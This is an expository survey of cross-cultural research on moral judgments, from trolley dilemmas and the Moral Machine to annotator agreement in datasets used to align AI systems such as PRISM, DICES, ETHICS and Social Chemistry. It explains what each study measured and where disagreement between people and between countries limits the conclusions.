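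Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers to all three dilemmas from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website built to study dilemmas for self-driving cars. Averaged across countries, 81 percent of participants would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries. Earlier studies were less clear about Switch and Loop. In a 19-country project, two countries showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, but with small samples (a median of 39 people per case).

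Acceptance of sacrifice differed a good deal between countries. People in the United States accepted it much more often than people in China or Japan, though Awad and colleagues warn that this comparison exaggerates the difference between West and East. The United States is among the most accepting Western countries, and China and Japan are among the least accepting Eastern ones. The gap between Loop and Footbridge also varied between countries, even where samples were large.

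The share of people who accept an action can matter more to a developer than how the actions rank. The share who would push the man in Footbridge averages 51 percent but varies widely, so a majority would push him in some countries and refuse in others. A dataset that recorded only each country's majority verdict would therefore contain opposite labels, even though people in all of these countries find pushing him harder to accept than pulling a switch.

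Part of the difference may come from what people are willing to say. Awad and colleagues compared the answers with relational mobility, a measure of how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Where mobility is low, a lost friend is harder to replace, and other research has found that people distrust those who would sacrifice one to save five. Across the 23 countries with data, people in countries with lower mobility tended to accept the sacrifice less (correlations of 0.56 to 0.67, depending on the case). Awad and colleagues think social pressure could keep people from voicing an unpopular view or could change the view itself. A correlation between countries can't distinguish these two effects.

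One result from outside the industrialised world fits this explanation poorly. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice among a horticultural population in Nicaragua. Small-scale societies tend to be close-knit and organised by kinship, so friends would presumably be hard to replace. The result comes from a single population, but the website was very unlikely to have reached people like these. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of their participants were young, college-educated men.

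### Which features of the cases matter

People may find Footbridge worse than Switch because the bystander uses the man's death as a means, because he pushes the man with his own muscles, or both. The psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues separated these factors in 2009 by testing extra cases, including one in which the bystander flips a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor. They found that people judged the act less acceptable when the bystander used personal force, especially when he also intended the harm.

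*Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters. Participants rated how acceptable the sacrifice was from 1 to 9. In all three clusters, they found it less acceptable when it required personal force, and also when the death was a means rather than a side effect.

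The evidence that the two factors strengthen each other was strong only in the Western cluster. Bago and colleagues measured it with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypothesis that an effect exists with how well they fit the hypothesis that it doesn't. They counted a Bayes factor above 10 as strong evidence. The Bayes factor was about 150 billion in the Western cluster, 9.4 in the Southern and 0.6 in the Eastern.

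A factor of 0.6 hardly favours either hypothesis, so it doesn't show that Eastern participants lack this response. The Southern cluster had only 690 usable participants of the 1,800 planned. The researchers had excluded 80.6 percent of recruits, including people who already knew the trolley problem. When they put everyone back in, the evidence became strong in the Eastern cluster as well, but results for a second version of the story, set on a speedboat, were still inconclusive in the East and South. More people in those clusters had called the dilemmas confusing. Bago and colleagues note that the speedboat story was written for Americans and that participants elsewhere may have struggled to follow it.

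### Whom a car should spare

In the Moral Machine's main game, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the player chooses which of two groups dies. The scenarios vary nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they are crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) analysed 39.6 million of these choices from 233 countries and territories.

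The three strongest preferences worldwide were to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers measured each preference as the difference between the two groups' chances of being spared. For age the difference was 0.49, which means that in a straight choice between young and old, the young survive about 75 percent of the time and the old about 25 percent.

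Because this figure averages one-off choices, it doesn't show whether half the players always saved the young and the rest ignored age, or whether every player moderately favoured the young. Awad and colleagues found that no preference reversed when they grouped the 492,921 players who gave personal details by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion. But they were comparing the averages of large groups, which can be similar even when many people within the groups disagree.

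The researchers then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 players, and three clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan along with Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for the young was much weaker than elsewhere.
- The Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and territories with French influence. Players there favoured the young, women and the physically fit more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly.

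The clusters differ mostly in how strongly they favor each preference. Before clustering, the researchers rescaled each preference by how much it varied between countries, so players in a cluster with a low score for sparing the young may still spare them most of the time. The rescaling also makes small differences look as large as big ones. The clusters do seem to reflect something real, since they roughly match an independent map of cultures based on surveys and also appeared among players who looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions.

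Some weights varied with conditions in a player's country. Players from countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and players from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly.

The sample was self-selected, as in the trolley study. Awad and colleagues think it resembles the internet-connected people likely to buy self-driving cars early, and they warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive. The sample may also understate how much countries differ, because people in different countries who find and enjoy the same internet game, which began in English, are probably more alike than their compatriots are. The researchers also did not think that a popular preference had to become a rule. In 2017, a German ethics commission ruled that cars must not distinguish between people by age, which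 conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences in the data.

### How much intentions matter

Western courts treat a killing very differently depending on whether it was deliberate, and most people in the trolley studies also cared about the bystander's intentions. In 2016, H. Clark Barrett and colleagues tested whether intentions matter across cultures, in eight small-scale societies and two Western communities. People in every society gave some weight to intentions or mitigating circumstances when they judged a wrong. Societies varied greatly in how much weight they gave these factors and in which kinds of wrongdoing they made allowances for.

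In their trolley paper, Awad and colleagues write that some small-scale societies do not distinguish between deliberate and accidental wrongs. This may be true for some offences and not others, since a society can disregard intention for one kind of offence and consider it for another. Westerners do this too. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge some matters only by what someone visibly did and the result. Societies may therefore differ mainly in how many matters they judge this way.

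*The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) reports that Malagasy villagers expect incest to bring catastrophe even when the couple did not know they were related. Innocent people suffer the punishment, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Villagers understand the role of intention when they reason about other wrongs, and even about incest, though an outsider might conclude from these beliefs that they do not care about it. Astuti and Bloch argue that people are considering both who is to blame and how the act threatens society itself.

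An annotator asked "How bad was this?" could be rating how wrong the act was or how much the people involved are to blame. If Malagasy annotators rated unknowing incest as severely as deliberate incest, and Americans did not, their ratings would differ even if both groups placed equally little blame on a couple who didn't know they were related.

### Whether a question measures the same thing everywhere

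Psychologists test for this problem by checking measurement invariance. They assume that a person's answer to a question depends on an attitude they can't observe directly:

answer = τ + λ × attitude + error

Here λ is how strongly the attitude affects the answer, and τ is the average answer from people with an attitude of zero. Researchers estimate both from how answers to several related questions vary together, then compare the estimates between countries.

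The weakest form of invariance requires only that the same questions group together in every country. For example, the items meant to measure loyalty must form one group in each. If λ is also equal, a one-point difference in attitude changes answers by the same amount in each country, so researchers can compare countries on how attitudes relate to each other. They can compare countries' average scores only if τ is equal too.

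Suppose people in two countries care equally about purity. The average attitude is 3 and λ is 1 in both. People in each country answer a question about whether chastity is a virtue. In the first country τ is 0, so the average answer is 3. In the second, people learn at school to praise chastity whatever they privately think, so τ is 0.8 and the average answer is 3.8. A researcher who ignored τ would report that the second country cares more about purity.

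The Moral Foundations Questionnaire gives separate scores for five concerns, such as fairness and loyalty. *Decoding morality across cultures* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) explains that the theory behind it was meant to account for moral differences between cultures and treats the five concerns as universal. When Iurino and Saucier tested a short form in 27 countries in 2020, they did not find good support for this five-part structure. If the questions do not group together in the same way in each country, a "loyalty" score does not mean the same thing everywhere, and comparing countries' averages is premature.

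*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari and colleagues, 2023) revised the questionnaire to measure six moral concerns. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the societies that supply most participants in psychology studies.) The revision split fairness into equality (giving everyone the same) and proportionality (giving people what they have earned). The team first tried a pool of questions on 840 people in the United States and India, then tested the questionnaire in many more populations. The new version performed better across countries than the old one, but the relations between the six concerns still varied from one culture to another.

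In their comment on Curry and colleagues' study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment that suggests why the split was needed. Two players earned money together, and one did three times as much work as the other. The one who worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought it fairer to divide it equally. Both would agree that fairness is good, so they could get the same result on a questionnaire with a single fairness score.

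These problems affect comparisons within a country less. If people in one country give lower ratings to everything, their ratings of Switch, Loop and Footbridge will all be lower, but the order of the three will not change. The shared order of the trolley cases is therefore more trustworthy than any comparison of rating levels. A problem that affects only one question, as a confusing speedboat story might, could still change the order.

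### The values people say they live by

Questionnaires about values ask people to rate how important goals such as security or helping others are in their lives. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared average ratings of ten values, using representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries and samples of teachers and students from more than 50. The order was much the same nearly everywhere, with benevolence (caring for the people close to you), self-direction and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare and for nature) at the top, and power, tradition and stimulation at the bottom.

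This is the best evidence that cultures share a ranking and not just a direction. In *ValuesML*, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) consider Schwartz's theory robust in over 80 countries and the evidence for moral foundations more mixed. But they mainly mean that the values and the relations between them are robust, and they stress that individuals differ in how important they consider each value.

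People can disagree often even when their countries share the same average ranking of values. If two thirds of the people in each of two countries put kindness above power, both countries rank the two values the same way, but two randomly chosen people from the same country would disagree 44 percent of the time (2 × 2/3 × 1/3). Teachers and students may also be more alike across borders than the rest of the population.

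The more serious challenge is that people who endorse the same value can apply it differently. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite research in which people in both Brazil and the United Kingdom valued protecting the environment, but Brazilians associated it with saving water and Britons with recycling. Political disagreements can arise in the same way, with some people seeing a policy as humanitarian and others seeing it as harmful. A developer therefore can't use a shared ranking of abstract values to predict which of two concrete answers people in a given country will prefer.

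### Shared rules with different exceptions

Moral agreement across cultures is clearest in plain cases. The supplement to Curry and colleagues' study lists an earlier survey in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, which found a general consensus on how far people should tolerate various offences, how severely the state should punish them, and how they ranked against each other. So people from different cultures can agree even on rankings when they compare ordinary offences.

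Cultures agree less about whom a moral rule protects than about the rule itself. The codebook that Curry and colleagues gave their coders defines respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". Alfano and colleagues found a Bedouin saying that taking an enemy's cattle is an exploit to be proud of, not robbery, and an account of Pashtun villagers who admired daring theft by young men. Similarly, every culture prohibits some forms of homicide, as Awad and colleagues note in their trolley paper, but cultures disagree about what counts as self-defence or provocation and which crimes deserve death.

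Moral judgments also depend on the setting of the act. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn a wrong less severely if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved of it. An annotator may therefore judge an act more leniently in a story set in another country than in one set nearby, and two groups of annotators could rate the same story differently just because it is set closer to one of them.

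Moral judgments are most likely to differ when two accepted duties conflict. In another comment on Curry and colleagues' study, the philosopher David Wong recalls that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian philosopher Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both valued loyalty to parents and thought theft was wrong. A developer could expect people in most of the world to label stealing a neighbour's sheep as wrong. But labels from one country, or even one school of philosophers, can't represent everyone's views on whether the son should report the theft.

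## Which preferences about AI answers are shared across countries

A developer can expect people nearly everywhere to condemn theft, but can't expect them to agree on whether a chatbot should explain how to pick a lock. Several research teams have therefore asked people in different countries to judge AI answers, or the requests users send to AI systems. Most of these studies recruited English readers online, which leaves out much of the world.

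### Agreement with one company's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the version in force that August with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the others in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan.

Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts where the best behaviour was debatable, and ranked four answers to each. OpenAI generated three of the answers to cover different realistic opinions about how to respond, and its model GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants also explained their choices and scored rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer.

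The company then gave the Model Spec to a newer model, GPT-5 Thinking, which used it to rank the same answers. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and humility (for example, admitting uncertainty) and on fairness and objectivity. It was lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

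The 80 percent measures how often people agree with a model's reading of a document, and they could agree with each other much more or much less often than that. Suppose the figure counts pairs of answers, and that Ana in Chile and Kenji in Japan each agree with the model's choice on 80 pairs out of 100. They agree with each other on all 100 pairs if they reject its choice on the same 20, on 60 if they reject it on entirely different pairs, and on about 68 if their rejections are unrelated (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

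An average can also hide differences between countries. If the American third of the sample agreed with the model 90 percent of the time and everyone else 75 percent, the overall figure would still be 80 percent.

OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret the same rules differently, and that GPT-5 Thinking had already been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced its interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had learned about popular answers rather than from the rules. Participants could write their explanations in their own language but had to read English, which excluded anyone who read only Spanish or Japanese. They also judged each case in isolation, so someone could rank an erotic story first without considering whether children might use the chatbot.

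### What people say they want and what they choose

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded each person's own ratings in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which gives a more direct view of how people differ. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers born in 75 countries. They matched the British and American samples to census data and set similar quotas for other parts of the world, but the sample still leaned white, Western and educated.

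Participants first rated the importance of various qualities in a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness received average ratings between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Participants disagreed more about the importance of the chatbot's values, which received an average rating of 54 with a standard deviation of 26.

These crowd workers broadly wanted factual, well-written and helpful answers, though they may have meant different things by "helpful". Their ratings also correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers. Kirk and colleagues think the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain the mismatch.

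Each participant then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models from a pool of 21 replied to each opening message. The participant scored each reply from "terrible" to "perfect" and continued the conversation with their favorite. The researchers told the models to limit replies to 50 words so that length would not decide the result.

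People's preferences among models varied by topic and region. The small open model Zephyr did well on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. When the researchers drew random groups of 100 participants, the results varied so much that none of the top ten models stood out clearly.

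The regional rankings also mix different questions, because participants chose their own topics. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. To control for topic, Kirk and colleagues looked for groups of people who had asked the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. People within these groups still had different preferences.

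Participants in the American sample chose the most popular model 45 percent of the time when it appeared beside three others, while random choice would give 25 percent. This figure is weak evidence for Kirk and colleagues' conclusion that we should not expect a single model to satisfy everyone, though the conclusion may be right. Even if everyone had identical tastes, the best model might write the best of four answers only 45 percent of the time. Careless scoring would also lower the figure, as would the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found among PRISM annotators.

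Simulations give stronger evidence that it matters who supplies the labels. In each one, a small group of participants picked one model for everybody, and the choice was checked against how others had rated that model. Groups of 100 white Americans tended to pick models that the whole population liked slightly better than those picked by representative groups of 100, so a developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white groups. But non-white participants liked the white groups' choices less.

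### When the answers are too alike

People can reveal a preference only if the answers they compare differ in the relevant way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that answers written by language models often lack such differences.

They first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples. Participants read everything in a language of their country, which avoids the English-only problem. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose one of four answers to each.

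The researchers chose three of the answers to differ in values. On some prompts, one answer leaned towards religion and tradition, another towards reason and social change, and a third was balanced. Other prompts contrasted personal autonomy with economic and physical security. Both contrasts come from research on the World Values Survey, which found that they capture much of the variation in values worldwide. The fourth answer was the default reply of a Llama model.

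Zhang and colleagues scored every choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores on each contrast. Preferences had a similar spread in all five countries, with most people near the middle and substantial numbers leaning each way. A developer therefore could not infer a person's preference from nationality alone.

Part of this spread is due to chance. If the two contrasts had equal numbers of prompts, each participant saw about seven prompts per contrast. Someone who picked at random among the three chosen answers would have an expected score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so they could easily appear to have a preference. Each model's score varies less by chance because it averages over the full set of prompts. This difference exaggerates how much more people vary than models do.

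In English, 21 leading models almost always favored the secular and autonomy-minded side, and chance cannot explain why they all leaned the same way. Only 41 percent of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both contrasts. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

This uniformity limits what annotators can teach a model. Suppose a user writes that he is struggling with a loss, and two annotators, Maria and Tom, compare possible replies. Both like warmth, but Maria wants a reply that draws on faith and Tom dislikes one. Their preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with this difference between the scores of two replies:

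score difference = 1 × (difference in warmth) + w × (difference in religious content)

For Maria w is 3, and for Tom it is −3. If the model offers two secular replies and one is a point warmer, the second term is zero for both annotators, and each picks the warmer reply 73 percent of the time. This would be true for any value of w, so their labels on such pairs can't show that they disagree, however many they judge. If the two replies are equally warm but only one offers religious comfort, Maria picks the religious one 95 percent of the time and Tom picks it 5 percent of the time.

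Pairs of the second kind are rare when developers simply ask a model for several answers. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15 percent of sets of four answers contained at least one traditional reply, and 30 percent contained at least one that emphasised security. When they asked a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values", those shares rose to 60 and 53 percent.

The researchers tested how much this matters by training models on PRISM's prompts. An AI judge picked whichever answer better fitted one value, such as tradition, and the researchers checked whether a model trained on these choices had moved towards that value. With ordinary answers, the trained models fitted the value better than their original versions little more than half the time. Using PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, did not help. With the deliberately varied answers,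 the trained models did better about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Since the judge applied the same value throughout, inconsistent annotators cannot have caused the weak results with ordinary answers.

The result also means that agreement between countries may not reflect shared preferences. Annotators in Brazil and France might choose the same answer because they want the same thing, or because the options didn't differ in any way the two groups disagree about.

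Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers. In PRISM, each prompt normally has one annotator, so researchers have to search for matching questions to see where people disagree.

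### Offensive comments in eight regions

People agree much less about which comments are offensive than about whether an AI system should be factual. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 40 English social media comments on a five-point scale, and at least three people from every region rated each comment.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) used these labels to compare agreement within a region with agreement between that region and the rest of the world. The first column below gives alpha, and the second a similar measure for pairs of people from different groups.

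| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Arab culture | 0.133 | 0.113 |
| Latin America | 0.129 | 0.112 |
| Oceania | 0.118 | 0.103 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 |
| Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) | 0.087 | 0.087 |

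Most of the disagreement already exists among people from the same region. Two North Americans disagreed about 86 percent as often as chance would predict (an alpha of 0.143), while a North American and someone from another region disagreed about 89 percent as often. Grouping people by their moral values did not reliably produce more agreement within groups. Davani and colleagues sorted participants into six groups by their answers to the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and alpha within these groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18.

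All these figures are lower than they would be for ordinary comments. The researchers chose half of the comments because earlier annotators had tended to disagree about them, and another 40 percent because the comments mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation.

Language may also have lowered agreement. Participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand about 6 percent of the comments, compared with 2 to 4 percent elsewhere. Since people in mostly English-speaking regions are unlikely to have understood less, some participants elsewhere may have labeled comments they only partly understood.

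Davani and colleagues report that regions disagreed most about comments that mention social groups. One comment complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries called it offensive, but majorities in the other four regions did not.

However, a regional majority may consist of two people out of three. If exactly half the people in every region found a comment offensive, the eight majorities would still split four against four about 27 percent of the time. The researchers measured regional disagreement by the standard deviation of the eight verdicts, which averaged 0.47 for comments about social groups. The standard deviation of eight coin tosses would average between 0.46 and 0.50, depending on the formula. People clearly disagree about these comments, but we can't tell from this measure whether the disagreement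 is between regions.

### Who thinks a chatbot is unsafe

Researchers can more clearly distinguish differences between groups from differences between individuals when more people judge each item. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Between 60 and 70 annotators from the United States and India judged each of 990 conversations. Another 123 annotators, all in the United States, judged 350 more, and the researchers removed 19 of these annotators for poor work.

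Annotators answered a list of questions about harm, bias, misinformation and politics, and the researchers counted a "yes" to any of them as a judgment that the conversation was unsafe. The majority verdict still differed from that of in-house safety experts on 34 percent of the 350 conversations. The experts called 30 percent of all the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and the reverse happened in 4 percent.

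*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one conversation that Black and White annotators rated differently. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70 percent called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White annotators.

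Even here, people within each group often disagreed. Two randomly chosen Black annotators would give different verdicts 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and two White annotators 46 percent of the time. One Black and one White annotator would differ 56 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.36). The racial difference is large enough to reverse the majority verdict, but it adds only 10 to 14 percentage points to the disagreement within each group.

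Prabhakaran and colleagues found that race made less difference across all 350 conversations. Alphas within racial groups ranged from 0.145 to 0.215, and agreement with people outside the group ranged from 0.159 to 0.189. White annotators as a whole agreed slightly less with each other than with everyone else.

When raters were grouped by both race and gender, white men had an alpha of 0.218 among themselves, largely because they tended to call conversations safe, while Asian women had an alpha of 0.073. Asian women agreed more with outsiders (0.134) than with each other, so a developer could not treat one Asian woman's ratings as representative of the group. But each of these two groups had only nine members, so one or two unusual people could change the figures considerably.

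Homan and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically, using 101,286 overall judgments by 252 people. A model that included only the identity of the annotator and the conversation explained 58.8 percent of the variance. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised the figure to 60.4 percent.

Neither the extra 1.6 points nor the 28.1 percent of variance that the added factors explain by themselves measures how much of the disagreement comes from demographic groups. The 1.6 points leave out average differences between groups, because the first model already includes them in each annotator's personal tendency to call conversations unsafe. The 28.1 percent overstates the effect of demographics, because the added factors include the phase of data collection, which had the largest effect, and the last phase used different conversations.

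### Extreme and borderline harms

People might still agree about the most dangerous requests, even if they disagree about rude comments and provocative conversations. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PluriHarms* with 100 crowd workers in the United States. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, from harmless to clearly harmful. In one example they gave the model, the mildest request is about how a lock works inside, the middle one is about how to open a basic lock with everyday items, and the worst is for a quick and quiet way to pick a house lock without leaving a trace.

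The researchers selected 150 requests, most of them borderline, and every participant rated all of them from 0 to 100. Participants disagreed more about requests between 0.4 and 0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1. One request that divided them was for the objects that academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm. Either a student writing an essay or a person in danger might ask this.

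The evidence for agreement at the extremes is weaker. Only about nine of the 150 requests were meant to come from the two lowest and two highest levels. The instructions also gave participants a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and one about trafficking children as an example of 100. People who see such examples will probably place similar requests near the ends of the scale. All participants lived in the United States, so the study cannot show whether people in other countries agree about the same extremes.

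The content of a request predicted its ratings much better than the traits of the person rating it. Features of the requests explained 27.3 percent of the variance in ratings, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 percent, or 6.9 percent when the researchers allowed for traits acting in combination. People gave higher ratings to requests involving harm to children, self-harm or crime, and lower ratings to requests involving psychological or social harm.

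People who had encountered more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Race, income and religion did not predict ratings by themselves. Li and colleagues note that the design limits how much traits can explain. A person's education is the same for all 150 requests, so by itself it can explain only why she tends to rate high or low overall, not why she finds one request worse than another.

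Individuals differed in ways that these traits did not capture. The researchers had the language model GPT-4.1 predict 50 of a participant's ratings from the other 100. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead. A developer could therefore learn more about a user's view of harm from her own earlier judgments than from the group's average.

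Some of that improvement may come from how people use the scale, because someone who rates every request higher than others do may still rank the requests in the same order.

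## What datasets of moral judgments have taught models

Since 2020, researchers have built large datasets of direct judgments about right and wrong, which ratings of a request's harmfulness do not record. They train a language model on some of the labels and test it on the rest, so a high score means the model can predict annotators' judgments of new cases. The value of that score depends on how the researchers chose the cases, and several teams removed disagreement from their data before training.

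### Clear cases in ETHICS

The ETHICS dataset has more than 130,000 examples in five parts, most of them based on a tradition in moral philosophy. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had English-speaking crowd workers from the United States, Canada and Britain write most of the items. The team took longer stories from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Other workers then relabeled the written items, and the team discarded those on which workers agreed too little.

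| Part | What the model judges | Items the team kept | Score from guessing | Best score in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim that someone deserves something, is reasonable | At least 4 of 5 workers agreed | 6.3% | 59.9% |
| Duty | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty of a job, is reasonable | At least 4 of 5 agreed | 6.3% | 64.1% |
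| Virtue | Whether a character trait fits what someone did | All 3 agreed | 8.2% | 64.1% |
| Well-being | Which of two events is more pleasant | Most of 7 agreed with the ranking | 50% | 81.9% |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong | At least 4 of 5 agreed, or 95% of votes on Reddit | 50% | 90.4% |

The scores for justice, duty and virtue look low because a model got credit only if it judged every item in a group of related items correctly. A model that judged each of four justice items correctly 88 percent of the time would get all four right only about 60 percent of the time, if its errors were independent.

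The small models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, learned something less stable than a moral principle. One BERT model gave a 55 percent probability that a narrator was clearly wrong to advise "Lauren" to get sterilized "to improve the gene pool". Changing the name to "Ruth" lowered the probability to 46 percent, which reversed the verdict. A RoBERTa model learned to score events for well-being using the same formula that reward models use. It scored winning $100,000 slightly above winning $101,000.

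Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment because they wanted to test basic moral knowledge. This makes sense, since a model that labels kicking a dog acceptable fails that test regardless of its judgments on mercy killing. The remaining judgments also seem to hold across cultures. When ten Indian workers relabeled each short commonsense item in the test set, their majority verdict matched the original label 93.9 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings.

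*JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, also excludes items that split its annotators. Agreement ranges from 0.78 for the duties of a role and for impartial treatment to 0.18 for well-being. People apparently agree more about what a teacher owes her students than about which events make life better.

### What selection by agreement removes

Suppose a researcher collects 100 moral questions. Everyone agrees about 80 of them, but people split 60 to 40 on each of the other 20, such as whether a doctor may help a dying patient to end her life. A model answers 95 percent of the clear questions correctly and sides with the majority on half of the contested ones, so it scores 86 percent. If the researcher removes the contested questions, the same model scores 95 percent.

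Two models could give identical answers to the clear questions, while one always approves of helping the patient to die and the other always condemns it. Both would score 95 percent on the filtered test, so a developer couldn't use it to tell them apart. The filtered labels would also give a model trained on them no evidence of what people think about such cases, or even that people disagree.

Filters like the one in ETHICS also let some contested items through. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, at least four of five randomly chosen workers will agree 42 percent of the time. Eight or nine of the 20 contested questions would therefore pass the filter, and nothing in the data would distinguish them from settled ones. About a fifth of those that passed would be labeled with the minority's answer.

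Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 Reddit stories on which votes had split roughly evenly and tested whether their models were less confident about these than about clear stories. Three models had a ROC AUC between 0.56 and 0.69, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Training on clear cases had taught them little about where people disagree, though models of that size may also have had trouble following long stories.

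### Rules of thumb and expected agreement

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) keeps controversial opinions and labels them as controversial. The dataset contains 292,000 rules of thumb that crowd workers wrote about 104,000 one-sentence situations, taken from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules included "It is unacceptable to injure a person" and "It is OK to want to take revenge".

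Workers labeled each rule on 12 dimensions, including how good or bad the action is according to the rule, whether the action is legal, and how much social pressure surrounds it. They also estimated what share of people would agree with the rule, choosing one of five bands from under 1 percent to over 90 percent. A worker who disagreed with a rule still had to record the judgment stated in it, and could show disagreement only by choosing a lower band.

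The band therefore mixes a worker's guess about public opinion with the worker's own view, and for most rules it comes from one worker. The 137 workers were 89 percent white, and nearly all had lived in the United States for at least ten years. When 50 of them labeled the same 400 rules, women and city dwellers expected somewhat more agreement than others did.

Models learned the moral judgments much better than the expected agreement. In one test, a model had to write a rule or an action that fitted a situation and a given set of labels, and people checked whether the result matched. These are the shares of matches for GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model trained on the dataset:

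| Label | Rule picked at random | GPT-2 XL | Human-written rule with its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good or bad the action is | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| How many people agree with the rule | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The model came close to the rate at which people confirmed the dataset's own labels for moral judgment, but neither it nor any other model tested did better than a random rule on agreement. The agreement label gave the models little to learn from, since people confirmed the original band less than half the time. If most rules also fell into the same one or two bands, a random rule would often match by chance.

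A dataset can also include a rule that people dispute without recording the opposing view. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) notes that most of the situations it took from Social Chemistry had rules supporting only one side. Its researchers had to add the opposing rules, mainly by swapping words such as "okay" for their opposites.

### Real quarrels with split verdicts

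Another dataset, *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), keeps the actual votes. It contains 32,766 anecdotes from "Am I the Asshole?" and 626,714 verdicts from readers. A reader could blame the author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. In one anecdote, a man said "Sorry, not interested" to a salesman and shut the door on him, and all seven voters blamed the salesman. Readers were divided on other anecdotes.

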